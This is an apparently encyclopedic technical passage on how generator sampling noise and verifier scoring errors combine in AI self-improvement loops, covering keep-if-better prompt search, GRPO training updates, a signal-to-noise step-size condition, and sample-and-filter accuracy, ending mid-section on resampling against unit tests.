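# Noisy verifiers and noisy generators in iterative self-improvement

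## The improvement loop and what noise means in it

Iterative self-improvement is the repeated use of an AI system to improve its own answers, instructions, code or weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Every such procedure combines a *generator* with a *verifier*. The generator, usually a language model, writes an answer, an edit or a new version of the system. The verifier scores or accepts what the generator proposes. It can be a test suite, a proof checker, a benchmark, a reward model (a network trained to predict ratings) or a language model acting as judge. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers on such systems, defines "better" as better according to some evaluator.

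The generator and the verifier both make errors, and researchers call both kinds of error "noise". The word covers quite different defects, only some of which shrink with more samples. It is also used for a wide spread among proposals, which often helps.

### The loop and its three forms

In each round of an improvement loop, the generator proposes something, the verifier scores it, and an update rule keeps, discards or learns from the proposal according to its score. The next round starts from the result. *Bayesian Optimization for a Better Dessert*, by Kochanski, Golovin and colleagues, describes 144 rounds of such a loop at Google, run to improve chocolate chip cookies. Optimization software suggested amounts of sugar, salt, vanilla and chocolate, and bakers made the recipe. In Pittsburgh, volunteers tasted a control cookie and rated the new ones against it. The software then revised its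 estimate of what people like and suggested the next recipes. Both the proposals and the scores were uneven. By the software's final estimate, the average recipe baked in Pittsburgh was about as good as one drawn at random from the permitted ranges. About 31 people returned forms at each Pittsburgh tasting, good tastiness scores were hard to get, and the recipe that came out best in California had much less sugar than one of the two Pittsburgh favourites.

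In AI systems the loop takes three main forms, which differ in what carries over to the next round.

*Sampling and filtering* changes the output but not the model. The model writes many answers to one problem, the verifier scores them, and the system returns the answer with the best score, or any answer that passes.

A *keep-if-better loop* holds one current version of a prompt or program. In each round, the generator writes a modified version, which replaces the current one if it scores higher. *Verifier Noise Is a Temperature* (Li, 2026) includes the program-search systems FunSearch and AlphaEvolve and the prompt optimizer GEPA in this family. Some of these loops score the current version again at every comparison, as GEPA does with a small batch of tasks. Others store the score a version received when it was accepted and compare new versions against that, so a lucky score persists. In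 the experiments in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026), the generator receives the current instruction, a description of the task and four failures, and writes four rewrites. The rewrite that scores best on a small set of questions replaces the current instruction if it scores higher.

*Training on scored outputs* changes the model's weights by gradient steps. The gradient lists, for each weight, how fast the average score would rise if that weight alone increased slightly. A gradient step moves all the weights a short way in the gradient's direction, and the step size sets how far. Long steps can overshoot because the gradient describes the slope only near the current weights. Nobody can compute the gradient of true quality directly, so the training program estimates it from a finite batch of scored outputs.

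The best-known version of this third form is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier error, describes how it works. The model writes a group of answers to each problem. A program compares each final answer with an answer key, or runs the model's code against tests, and gives a reward of 1 or 0. Training then makes the answers that scored above their group's average more likely and the others less likely. In a common method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), each answer's weight in the update is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers pass, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each passing answer gets a weight of +1.73 and each failing one gets −0.58.

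If all eight pass or all eight fail, every weight is zero and the problem contributes nothing to the step. Chojecki (2025), in *Self-Improving AI Agents through Self-Play*, proves more generally that if a verifier gives every output the same score, the expected training update is zero, because reinforcing all outputs equally does not change the model on average.

### True quality and measured score

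*True quality* is the score that unlimited, error-free evaluation would give. For an answer to a mathematics problem, it is whether the answer is correct. For a prompt, it is the share of all questions of the relevant kind that a model would get right with that prompt. The loop never has access to true quality and acts on a measured score instead. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for training runs. It records both the reward that training maximizes, which comes from the actual verifier, and the "oracle" reward that a faultless verifier would give.

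The two numbers can differ even when the answer key is perfect. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, divides the gap into prediction noise, which arises because a model gives different answers to the same question on different tries, and data noise, which arises because a test contains only some of the questions it could equally well have used. In Wang's example, one model gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and another gets 52. With a different hundred questions, the first model's count would typically have shifted by about 5, so a lead of 2 is not evidence that the second model is better. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models of middling accuracy must differ by about 11 points for a conventional significance test to distinguish them. Comparing the models problem by problem and averaging several answers to each problem lowers that threshold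 to between 2 and 4 points.

Researchers therefore estimate true quality with a *held-out score*, measured on items that the loop never used for selection or training. Hu and Tang held out 600 questions, but their estimates of a single rewrite's effect still had a standard error of 1.5 to 2 points.

### What "generator noise" can mean

*Sampling variance* is the scatter in an update that comes from using a finite number of outputs. A model that solves a problem half the time will usually get two to six of eight attempts right, and each count produces a different update. When a model acts in an environment, the environment adds more scatter. *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026) points out that two similar attempts by an agent may meet different tool failures or rate limits, so comparing them mixes the agent's behaviour with its luck. Larger batches average out this scatter.

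A *low hit rate* is a different problem. The hit rate, *p*, is the probability that one sample from the generator is correct. A group of *G* samples contains at least one correct answer with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*G*, a formula that *Where to Spend Rollouts* (2026) uses to decide how many samples to draw for each problem. At a hit rate of 3%, a group of sixteen contains a correct answer only 39% of the time. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) reports hit rates of a few percent on its hard training problems, where most groups of sixteen contain no correct answer. A loop with a good verifier can still find good outputs at a low hit rate, but it needs many samples to do so.

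With *missing coverage*, more attempts do not help, because the generator never produces a correct output. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) ran a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on a large collection of mathematics problems and found that fewer than half yielded a correct answer in 32 attempts. On the others, a group of that size gives an update of exactly zero. These failures do not show that all of those problems are out of reach, because a problem with a hit rate of 1% produces 32 straight failures 72% of the time. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, the untrained model solved 24% of the hard problems within 64 samples, that share was still rising at 64, and a higher limit on answer length raised it to 44%. Finite sampling cannot distinguish a very low hit rate from a hit rate of zero, though for a loop with a fixed budget the difference may not matter much.

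Training may also raise a model's hit rate while lowering its coverage. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) therefore measures both success on a single try and success within 256 tries.

A *harmful average proposal* occurs mainly in loops that edit something. The *proposal bias*, μ, is the average true effect of a proposed change. It is often negative, as when a model asked to improve a well-tuned prompt mostly makes it worse. In Hu and Tang's runs, the first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped. After that, only 4 to 39% of rewrites improved on the current version, depending on the setting, and the average effect was between −0.2 and −13.5 percentage points. Larger batches measure this average more precisely but don't make it less harmful.

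That leaves the *proposal spread*, written *s*, which is the standard deviation of the true effects of proposed changes. A generator whose edits range from a 6-point loss to a 4-point gain has a wide spread. Although spread would be hard to tell from noise in a chart of proposals, selection cannot work without it, as a small calculation shows.

Suppose two generators have the same proposal bias of −1 point. Every edit from generator A lowers true quality by exactly 1 point. Half of generator B's edits raise it by 4 points and half lower it by 6. Each round, the generator proposes one edit, and the loop keeps it if it scores higher than the current version. With a perfect verifier, A's loop rejects every edit and makes no progress, while B's loop accepts every good edit and gains 2 points per round on average. If the verifier's measurement of each change has a random error with a standard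 deviation of 2 points, A's loop accepts 31% of its edits by chance and loses about 0.3 points per round on average, while B's loop still gains 1.95.

| | Generator A (no spread) | Generator B (wide spread) |
|---|---|---|
| Average true effect of an edit | −1 point | −1 point |
| Expected change per round, perfect verifier | 0 | +2 points |
| Expected change per round, measurement error of 2 points | −0.31 points | +1.95 points |

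Hu and Tang treat the case of Generator A formally. When a generator has no spread and a negative bias, and each round uses fresh questions, every accepted change shows a gain on the measured score while the held-out score drifts downward. Plant breeding offers a harmless version of this. Roll-Hansen (2009), in *Sources of Wilhelm Johannsen's Genotype Theory*, describes work published in 1903 in which the Danish botanist Johannsen selected among beans that all descended from one self-fertilizing plant. Selection did not change the hereditary type, because he was choosing among genetic copies. The beans differed visibly, but *Digitalizing breeding in plants*, a review of breeding methods, explains that differences within such a line come from the environment.

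In the training form of the loop, spread is how much the outcomes within a group differ. With rewards of 1 and 0 and a hit rate of *p*, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*). *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) shows that the GRPO training signal is largest at a hit rate of one half, where this variance peaks, and vanishes at 0 and 1.

### What "verifier noise" can mean

When the verifier gives a graded score, the *measurement error*, *e*, summarizes its random error. It is the standard deviation of the error on one measured change, which is 2 points in the example above. When the verifier only accepts or rejects, two rates replace *e*. The *false positive rate* is the share of wrong outputs that the verifier accepts, and the *false negative rate* is the share of correct outputs that it rejects.

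Real verifiers make one kind of error more often than the other. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones on a standard set of mathematics problems. A language model in the same role accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. Test suites for code tend to let errors through. On 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, a program that searched for weaknesses found a repair that was known to be wrong but still passed. In contrast, tests that a language model had written often rejected the correct repair. Gupta and Joshi conclude that which error is more common depends on what a verifier checks and who built it.

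A separate division concerns what the error depends on. Egashira and colleagues call an error *random* if, given whether the output is truly correct, it does not depend on the problem or the output in any further way. A coin that flips one verdict in ten is the standard model. An error is *systematic* if it is tied to some feature of the task or the output, such as a keyword or a format, so that it recurs whenever the feature does. Either kind can go in either direction:

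| | Random | Systematic |
|---|---|---|
| False positive | A judge with unstable verdicts happens to pass a wrong proof. | A judge approves a response that consists of nothing but a colon. |
| False negative | An overloaded server times out on a correct program. | A checker that compares text rejects "0.5" because the key has "1/2". |

Random and systematic errors need different remedies. Repeating the check reduces random error. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) has a model judge each candidate several times, then applies a threshold to the share of "correct" verdicts to discard the ambiguous cases. Repetition doesn't help with the checker that rejects "0.5", because it will do so every time. The rate of systematic errors can also change during training. A coin-flipping verifier has the same false positive rate throughout, but if a verifier tends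 to accept answers containing some keyword, its false positive rate can rise as the model uses the keyword more.

Some errors start out random and become systematic through reuse. Many keep-if-better loops randomly draw a set of, say, sixteen questions once and score every version on them. A version that happens to suit those sixteen then gets the same undeserved credit each time the loop scores it.

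### The question in exact form

Write *Q*ₜ for true quality after round *t*. A step is worth taking if the expected change is positive:

E[*Q*ₜ₊₁ − *Q*ₜ] > 0,

where the average runs over everything random in the round, both what the generator proposes and how the verifier scores it. For a keep-if-better loop with one proposal per round, the left side equals E[Δ · *a*(Δ)]. Here Δ is the true effect of the proposed change and *a*(Δ) is the probability that the verifier scores a change of that size as an improvement. The generator determines how Δ is distributed and the verifier determines *a*, so neither error rate settles the sign by itself. In sampling and filtering, the corresponding quantity is the probability that the returned answer is correct, minus the hit rate of a single sample. In training it is the change in true quality after one gradient step, which Chojecki bounds with a condition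 on the signal-to-noise ratios of generator and verifier.

The loop should run only if the expected change is positive. Effort should go to whichever factor would raise that expected change most if it improved a little: hit rate, coverage, proposal bias, proposal spread, sampling variance or one of the verifier's several kinds of error.

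## One training step: how the two noises add up

When a loop trains on scored outputs, the generator's sampling noise and the verifier's errors both affect the model through the update to its weights. Chojecki's *Variance Inequality* (December 2025) combines them in a condition under which one gradient step raises true quality on average. A short enough step can nearly always make the average gain positive, so in practice it matters more how fast the loop improves, which the same calculation gives.

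### The parts of an update

Let *g* be the true gradient of quality *Q* at the current weights, and *ĝ* the estimate that training computes from a batch of scored outputs. A step of size η changes the weights by η*ĝ*. Chojecki writes the estimate as a sum of four vectors:

*ĝ* = ρ*g* + *u* + *v* + *b*

The useful part of the update is ρ*g*, where *g* is the true gradient. The alignment coefficient ρ is 1 if the average update matches *g*, 0 if it has no component along *g*, and negative if it points backwards. The generator noise *u* is the scatter from sampling, and the verifier noise *v* is the scatter from random scoring errors. Both average to zero. The bias *b* is a systematic error that recurs in every batch. Chojecki assumes that *b* is small enough to ignore and that *u* and *v* are uncorrelated with each other and with *g*.

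Each noise has a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of the gradient divided by the average squared length of the noise:

SNR(G) = ‖*g*‖² / E‖*u*‖² and SNR(V) = ‖*g*‖² / E‖*v*‖²

At an SNR of 0.1, the noise vector is about three times as long as the gradient. Training can still work, because these vectors have one coordinate per weight, and random noise spread over millions of coordinates is almost perpendicular to the gradient. On average it moves the model neither up nor down the slope. It does harm only because the slope changes along the way, which a second-order expansion of *Q* takes into account:

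*Q*(new) − *Q*(old) ≈ η *g*·*ĝ* + ½η² *ĝ*·*Hĝ*

Here *H* is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the slope changes in each direction. Suppose that the curvature is nowhere greater than *L*. The last term is then at worst −½η²*L*‖*ĝ*‖². On average over the noise, *g*·*ĝ* equals ρ‖*g*‖², and the squared length of *ĝ* is the sum of the squared lengths of its parts. So

E[Δ*Q*] ≥ ηρ‖*g*‖² − ½η²*L*(ρ²‖*g*‖² + E‖*u*‖² + E‖*v*‖²).

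The right-hand side is positive, and the step helps on average, if

ρ > (η*L*/2) · (ρ² + 1/SNR(G) + 1/SNR(V)).

The product η*L* is the step size scaled by the curvature. Without noise and with ρ = 1, the condition reduces to η*L* < 2, which is the limit from overshooting alone.

### When a clean verifier rescues a noisy generator

If ρ = 1 and η*L* = 0.1, a twentieth of the noise-free limit, the two inverse SNRs must sum to less than 19. A generator with an SNR of 0.1 contributes 10, so the verifier needs an SNR above 1/9, or about 0.11. A generator with an SNR of 0.05 contributes 20, which is too much even with a perfect verifier.

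Chojecki writes of such cases that extreme noise in generation or verification "cannot be compensated by the other". This seems to conflict with Chojecki's corollary on "verifier SNR dominance", that for any finite generator noise a clean enough verifier makes the expected gain positive. The first statement holds at a fixed step size. The corollary applies only to steps that would be short enough with a perfect verifier, which means η*L* below 2ρ/(ρ² + 1/SNR(G)). For a generator SNR of 0.05 that limit is 0.095, so the step in the example was slightly too long. At η*L* = 0.05 the inverse SNRs may sum to 39, so a verifier with an SNR above 0.053 is good enough for this generator.

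By the same algebra, a clean enough generator makes up for any finite verifier noise once the step is short enough. In fact neither part has to improve. Solving the inequality for η, Chojecki finds that every step shorter than

η_max = 2ρ / [*L*(ρ² + 1/SNR(G) + 1/SNR(V))]

raises quality on average, whatever the noise, provided that ρ is positive. With both SNRs at 0.1, the window runs up to η*L* = 0.095. A trainer who is free to choose the step size therefore never has to lose quality to random noise alone. The noise determines how short the steps must be, and so how many of them an improvement takes.

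### The gain at the best step size

As a function of η, the lower bound on the gain is a parabola that starts at zero, returns to zero at η_max and peaks halfway between. At the peak, the step gains at least

(‖*g*‖²/2*L*) · ρ² / (ρ² + 1/SNR(G) + 1/SNR(V)).

The factor ‖*g*‖²/2*L* is the improvement that the best noise-free step would guarantee. The fraction after it is the share of that improvement that remains despite the noise. Chojecki assumes that the two noises are equal when a model grades its own answers. If both SNRs are 0.1, the share is 1/21. A perfect verifier would raise it to 1/11, making the loop about 1.9 times as fast. The table gives this case and three others, all with ρ = 1.

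| SNR(G) | SNR(V) | Share of the noise-free pace | Speed-up from a perfect verifier | Speed-up from removing generator noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 4.8% | 1.9 times | 1.9 times |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.9% | 10.1 times | 1.1 times |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.9% | 1.1 times | 10.1 times |
| 10 | 10 | 83% | 1.1 times | 1.1 times |

The larger noise largely determines the rate of improvement, so reducing the smaller one helps little. This also limits how much a panel of judges can help. Averaging *M* independent judges divides 1/SNR(V) by *M*. Chojecki states that the step-size window then grows in proportion to *M*, but this is accurate only while verifier noise is much larger than everything else.

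These speed-ups also require a larger step size once the noise has fallen. If both SNRs start at 0.1 and η*L* stays at 0.01, making the verifier perfect raises the guaranteed gain per step by only 6%, because noise was reducing the gain only slightly at that step size.

The extreme case is a verifier with no random error, which leaves only ρ and SNR(G) in the inequality. *Mathematics and Coding are Universal AI Benchmarks* (Chojecki, 2025), a later paper by the same author, applies this case to formal proof checkers, which give the same verdict on the same proof every time. At a generator SNR of 0.1, such a loop would still run at only 9% of the noise-free pace. Chojecki sees the absence of verifier noise as a reason why self-improvement starts more easily in formal mathematics than in fields where people judge the results. The formula supports this where those judgements are much noisier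 than the sampling. Where the two noises are comparable, removing verifier noise would at most double the pace, and it may matter more that a proof checker makes few systematic errors for training to reinforce.

### Verifier error passes through the generator's samples

Chojecki advises practitioners whose training has levelled off to "strengthen the verifier, not the generator". The inequality is symmetric in the two SNRs, as Chojecki concedes, so it gives no reason to prefer one over the other. The case for the verifier is practical. A generator's outputs vary by nature, so adding judges or tests is usually the easier way to reduce the total noise. Whether it is easier in a given case depends on how much of the noise comes from the verifier, which depends partly on the generator.

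For each output, training computes a vector *s*, the gradient of the output's log-probability, which is the direction in which to move the weights to make that output more likely. The update is the average over the batch of each output's reward times its *s*. If the verifier adds an error ε to the true reward, it adds ε*s* to that output's contribution. Chojecki's own proof about panels of judges puts verifier noise in exactly this form. For a batch of *B* outputs and a scoring error with standard deviation τ,

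E‖*v*‖² = τ² E‖*s*‖² / *B*.

The generator noise has nearly the same form. Suppose that true rewards are 1 or 0, the hit rate is *p*, and training subtracts the mean reward, as GRPO does. If correct and wrong answers have vectors *s* of similar length, and a single sample is mostly noise, then E‖*u*‖² is about *p*(1 − *p*) E‖*s*‖² / *B*. In the ratio of the two, the common factors cancel:

E‖*v*‖² / E‖*u*‖² ≈ τ² / [*p*(1 − *p*)]

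The effect of verifier noise depends on how large the verifier's error is relative to the spread of true rewards. With the same scoring error of 0.2, verifier noise is 16% of generator noise at a hit rate of one half, but 137% at a hit rate of 3%, so upgrading the verifier would be worthwhile only on the hard problems. *RAGEN-2* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning for agents, proves a related bound. With *G* samples from one prompt, the ratio of signal length to noise length is at most √*G* times the ratio of the reward's standard deviation to the reward noise's standard deviation. Noise therefore dominates on a prompt where nearly every attempt earns the same reward, even if the verifier is fairly good.

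Because *B* divides both noises, a larger batch can substitute for a cleaner verifier. Removing all verifier noise reduces the total noise as much as multiplying the batch size by 1 + E‖*v*‖²/E‖*u*‖². In the example, that means a batch 16% larger at a hit rate of one half and 2.4 times as large at 3%. If both SNRs are 0.1, doubling the batch lowers each inverse SNR from 10 to 5. Their total is then 10, the same as with a perfect verifier and an unchanged generator.

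Whether to buy cleaner scores or score more attempts depends on how quickly the noise variance falls as the price per score rises. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, prove that zero-mean reward noise leaves the average update unchanged and adds at most a variance term that is proportional to the noise variance and shrinks as the number of attempts grows. For a fixed scoring budget, they show that the best price *c* per scored attempt minimizes *c* times the noise variance at that price. If variance falls proportionally faster than the price rises, the cleanest scores are best. If it falls more slowly, or cannot go below some floor at any price, cheap scores on many attempts are better. When scores come from averaging independent judges, the two options are equally good, because doubling the number of judges doubles the price and halves the variance.

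That budget covers only the scoring, however. Producing an attempt costs something too, and sampling noise counts as well as scoring noise. Minimizing the total noise for a total budget gives a best number of independent checks per attempt of

√[(cost of an attempt / cost of a check) · (E‖*v*‖² / E‖*u*‖²)],

where *v* is the noise from a single check. If an attempt costs 25 times as much as a check, the best number is five when the noises are equal, and two when verifier noise is 16% of generator noise. Long agent runs with cheap checks therefore justify repeated checking, and short answers with expensive judges do not.

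All of this assumes that scoring errors average to zero for every output. A verifier that can only accept or reject violates this assumption, because its errors can only lower the scores of correct answers and raise the scores of wrong ones. These errors shrink ρ as well as adding noise.

The product of reward and *s* also reveals a flaw in one of Chojecki's supporting results. The paper presents GRPO's comparison of answers within a group as a way to reduce verifier noise, and proves that the variance of the update is inversely proportional to group size. The proof assumes that rewards are independent of the vectors *s*. But the true gradient is the average product of reward and *s*, and *s* averages to zero, so under this assumption the true gradient is also zero. The proof therefore shows only that the average of pure noise shrinks as the sample grows, and establishes nothing about signal-to-noise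 ratios. Also, if the rewards are exact, the scatter that a larger group averages out is generator noise by the paper's own definition.

### How noisy real updates are

Training runs at different batch sizes show roughly how large these terms are. In *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter language model with GRPO on mathematics problems, sampling eight answers per problem and using 64 to 4,096 problems per batch. If noise makes up most of an update, the update's length falls with the square root of the batch size, which gives a slope of −0.5 on logarithmic axes. They measured a slope of −0.468 from 64 to 1,024 problems. Doubling the batch from 2,048 to 4,096 problems reduced the length to 0.823 of its previous value, whereas pure noise would have reduced it to 0.707.

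If the squared length of an update is a constant signal plus noise that halves whenever the batch doubles, the figure of 0.823 implies a combined SNR of about 0.55 at 2,048 problems and about 0.03 at 128. The same assumption predicts a slope of −0.46 across the smaller batches, close to the measured slope. The estimate is rough because the runs had reached different weights, but it suggests that the very low SNRs in the examples above are realistic. Programs can check answers to such problems with little random error, so most of the noise presumably came from sampling.

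Li and colleagues also reduced the noise without changing the learning rate, by doubling the batch from 128 to 256 problems. The model then needed 67% more samples to reach the target. It would have needed 100% more if the lower noise had brought no benefit. When they also raised the learning rate by a factor of √2, the model learned about as much per sample as it had with the smaller batch.

The factor is √2 rather than 2 because of the optimizer. For plain gradient steps, the best step size grows almost in proportion to the batch while noise dominates. Li and colleagues used Adam, which rescales updates so that their size hardly depends on the gradient's. For an update of fixed length ℓ at an angle φ to the true gradient, the guaranteed gain is ℓ‖*g*‖cos φ − ½*L*ℓ². The best length is proportional to cos φ, which grows as the square root of the batch while noise dominates. At that length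 the gain is (‖*g*‖²/2*L*)cos² φ, and cos² φ is approximately the fraction ρ²/(ρ² + 1/SNR(G) + 1/SNR(V)) given earlier. The best-step formula therefore holds at least approximately for Adam too. It may not be exact because Adam rescales the update to each weight separately, while this calculation rescales the update as a whole.

### What ignoring the bias leaves out

With *b* ignored, the average update is exactly ρ*g*. It points in the right direction whenever ρ is positive, and ρ only affects its length. A real verifier can also turn the average update away from the gradient. If *b* is perpendicular to *g*, its squared length joins the noise in the denominator, and the share of the noise-free pace becomes

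ρ² / (ρ² + ‖*b*‖²/‖*g*‖² + 1/SNR(G) + 1/SNR(V)).

Larger batches shrink the two noise terms but leave the bias term unchanged. Timor and colleagues similarly prove that when rewards are biased, averaging over more attempts reduces the variance of the update but leaves an error equal to the gradient of the average reward bias. An equal bonus for every output adds no error on average because its effect on the update cancels out. The error arises when the model can raise its reward by shifting towards outputs that the verifier overrates.

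Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, measured how bias and noise combine. They model the expected cosine between an update and the true gradient as

*c* / √(1 + ν/*B*),

where *c* is the cosine for an infinitely large batch and ν is the noise of a single sample relative to the average update. The square of this expression is the fraction above, with the bias included. In two simulated control tasks, a pendulum and a running robot, they estimated the true gradient from about two million attempts. They then determined *c* and ν at a batch size of 65,536 and predicted the cosine at six smaller sizes. The median error was 0.003 for the robot and 0.015 for the pendulum. That is strong support for the way the terms add up, though only for the total noise, since the rewards in these tasks were exact.

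Their training experiments compare proximal policy optimization (PPO), which gives a low-noise but biased estimate, with GRPO, which gives a noisier estimate that is closer to unbiased. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict the eventual reward from an unfinished attempt. Using these predictions usually reduces noise, but the critic's mistakes bias the update. GRPO has no critic. Suppose, for example, that PPO's update has *c* = 0.8 and ν = 500, and GRPO's has *c* = 1 and ν = 4,000. By the cosine formula, PPO's update points closer to the true gradient for batches up to about 5,700, and GRPO's points closer for larger batches.

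The actual runs followed this pattern. On mathematics problems with a 3-billion-parameter model, the best version of PPO led by 1.9 to 2.7 points at batches of 4 and 16 answers, but GRPO matched or beat every version of PPO at 1,024 and 4,096. On long tasks in a computer terminal, PPO led by up to 5.9 points at batches of 128 and 512 attempts, and the methods tied at 2,048. Wei and colleagues measured the gradients only in the control tasks, so for language models the explanation is only inferred from the scores.

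A larger batch can make up for a verifier's random error, *v*, but not for its systematic error, *b*. The advice to strengthen the verifier is therefore strongest for systematic error, which the Variance Inequality leaves out.

### Curvature and the shrinking gradient

The inequality is sufficient for improvement but not necessary. *L* is the greatest curvature in any direction, and the bound treats all the noise as if it fell in that direction. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (Chojecki, 2025), a companion paper, gives a finer version in which the noise penalty is ½η² Tr(*H*Σ), where Σ is the covariance of the combined noise and *H* now counts downward curvature as positive. The trace weights the noise in each direction by the curvature in that direction, so noise in flat directions adds no penalty.

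The difference can be large. Suppose that the noise spreads evenly over all directions, and that 1% of directions, including the gradient's, have curvature *L* while the rest are flat. In the example with η*L* = 0.1, the inverse SNRs can then sum to as much as 1,900 instead of 19, and the generator with an SNR of 0.05 no longer needs a shorter step. Reducing the noise also helps less. With both SNRs at 0.1, a perfect verifier now speeds up the loop by 9%, compared with a factor of 1.9 under the worst-case bound. The trade-off between batch size and verifier noise stays the same, because both noises are made of the same vectors *s* and so fall in much the same directions.

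A loop that satisfies the inequality at the start may not do so later. Both SNRs have ‖*g*‖² in the numerator, so they fall together as the model approaches a peak and the slope flattens. If η*L* = 0.1 and both SNRs start at 0.4, their inverses sum to 5, well below the limit of 19. If the gradient then halves while the noise stays the same, the sum rises to 20 and exceeds the limit. A perfect verifier would bring it down to 10, but the guarantee would fail again once the gradient had shrunk by another 27%. So a plateau doesn't show that the verifier is at fault. Halving the step size instead would raise the limit to 39. This would extend the guarantee slightly further than a perfect verifier would if the two noises are equal, and further still if the generator's noise is larger.

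In *Non-Uniform Noise-to-Signal Ratio in the REINFORCE Policy-Gradient Estimator*, Han and Yang (2026) calculated the exact ratio of noise to signal for simple control systems. The ratio typically rose as the policy approached its optimum, and in some cases it grew without limit as the policy's actions became less random. These systems have exact rewards, so the whole increase came from the generator. The pattern extends to pretraining on text, which involves no verifier of this kind. *LIBRA* (2026), a study of batch sizes, reports that gradient noise generally grows relative to the gradient's squared length as the loss falls. Some developers enlarge the batch during training. For example, DeepSeek-V3's batch grew from 3,072 to 15,360 sequences.

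A trainer can measure these quantities during a run. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) estimates the total noise by comparing the squared length of the gradient at batch sizes of 1 and 64. To isolate the verifier's part, a trainer could score one batch of outputs twice, with independent runs of the verifier, and compute an update from each set of scores. Both updates contain the same sampling noise, so half the average squared distance between them is E‖*v*‖². Errors that the verifier repeats on every run cancel, so this measures *v* but not *b*.

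## Sampling and checking: how far a good verifier makes up for a weak generator

Sampling and filtering leaves the model's weights unchanged. In its simplest version, the generator writes answers to one problem until the verifier accepts one, and the loop returns that answer. The chance that this answer is correct depends on the hit rate *p*, the false positive rate *f*, and the true positive rate *t*, which is the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts.

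### The exchange rate between hits and false positives

A share *pt* of all samples is correct and accepted, and a share (1 − *p*)*f* is wrong but accepted. The returned answer is therefore correct with probability *pt* / [*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*]. The formula is simpler in odds, meaning the probability of an event divided by the probability that it does not happen:

odds that an accepted answer is correct = *p*/(1 − *p*) × *t*/*f*

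The generator determines the first factor and the verifier the second. If the generator's odds of a correct answer halve, doubling *t*/*f* keeps the accuracy of accepted answers the same. Filtering is more accurate than taking a single sample whenever *t* is larger than *f*. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) derives the same accuracy from Bayes' rule and shows that the loop draws an average of 1 / [*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*] samples to get one the verifier accepts. The table gives some cases for a verifier that accepts 90% of correct answers.

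| Hit rate | False positive rate | Accepted answers that are correct | Average number of samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 91% | 10 |
| 1% | 1% | 48% | 53 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 90% | 100 |
| 1% | 0 | 100% | 111 |
| 0 | 1% | 0% | 100 |

When the hit rate drops from 10% to 1%, accuracy falls from 91% to 48%. Cutting the false positive rate from 1% to 0.1% brings it back to 90%, whereas accepting every correct answer with false positives still at 1% would raise it only to 50%. A verifier that rejects half of the correct answers but accepts only 0.1% of the wrong ones would reach 83%. False negatives mostly increase the number of samples needed and have less effect on accuracy than false positives do.

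The last two rows show the limits of how far a good verifier can make up for a weak generator. If the verifier has no false positives, the loop eventually returns a correct answer at any hit rate above zero, and a weak generator only makes it slower. At a hit rate of one in a million, the loop would need about 1.1 million samples. At a hit rate of zero, the loop always fails, and the verifier affects only whether it returns a wrong answer or runs forever.

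Generators tend to fail on the same problems, which limits how many new ones a second generator can solve. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, compared two small models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B, on 128 competition mathematics problems. Each model had 38 problems that it solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. Splitting the samples between the two models raised coverage by 1.6 points, compared with the 5 points expected if their failures had been independent.

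### How the budget changes what is worth improving

Real loops stop after some number of samples *N*. If returning nothing counts as a failure, Iyengar shows that the probability of success is

(*pt*/*s*) × [1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*], where *s* = *pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*.

The first factor is the accuracy of accepted answers, which caps the success rate however many samples are drawn. The bracketed term is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one answer. Improving the generator helps more when the sampling budget is small, but reducing false positives matters more as the budget grows. In the second row of the table, for example, the hit rate and false positive rate are both 1%. With ten samples, the loop succeeds 8.3% of the time. Doubling the hit rate would raise this to 15.9%, while eliminating false positives would raise it only to 8.6%. With a thousand samples, the loop succeeds 48% of the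 time. Doubling the hit rate would raise this to 65%, and eliminating false positives would raise it to nearly 100%.

How strict a verifier should be also depends on how many attempts the budget allows. Iyengar tested this on SWE-bench Verified, using a language model to estimate the probability that each software repair was correct. With one attempt per task, submitting every repair solved 32.5% of the tasks. Submitting only repairs with an estimated probability of at least 0.5 solved 25.1%, which implies that the filter rejected about 23% of the correct repairs, with no second attempt to replace them. A planning method fitted to a small labelled sample chose no filter for one attempt, a lenient filter for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

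The exchange rate applies to each problem separately, so the same verifier can be almost perfect on easy problems and nearly useless on hard ones. An average hit rate hides this difference. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved the 128 mathematics problems in 27% of its attempts on average. If every problem had that hit rate, ten attempts would solve 96% of them, but Iyengar's figure is 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems.

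### Resampling against unit tests

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) argued early on, in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, that imperfect verifiers limit how much this kind of loop can achieve. They used two sets of programming tasks, HumanEval and the simpler MBPP. The original tests served as the verifier, and much larger test suites determined whether a program was really correct. The models wrote at least 200 programs per task for HumanEval and 50 for MBPP.

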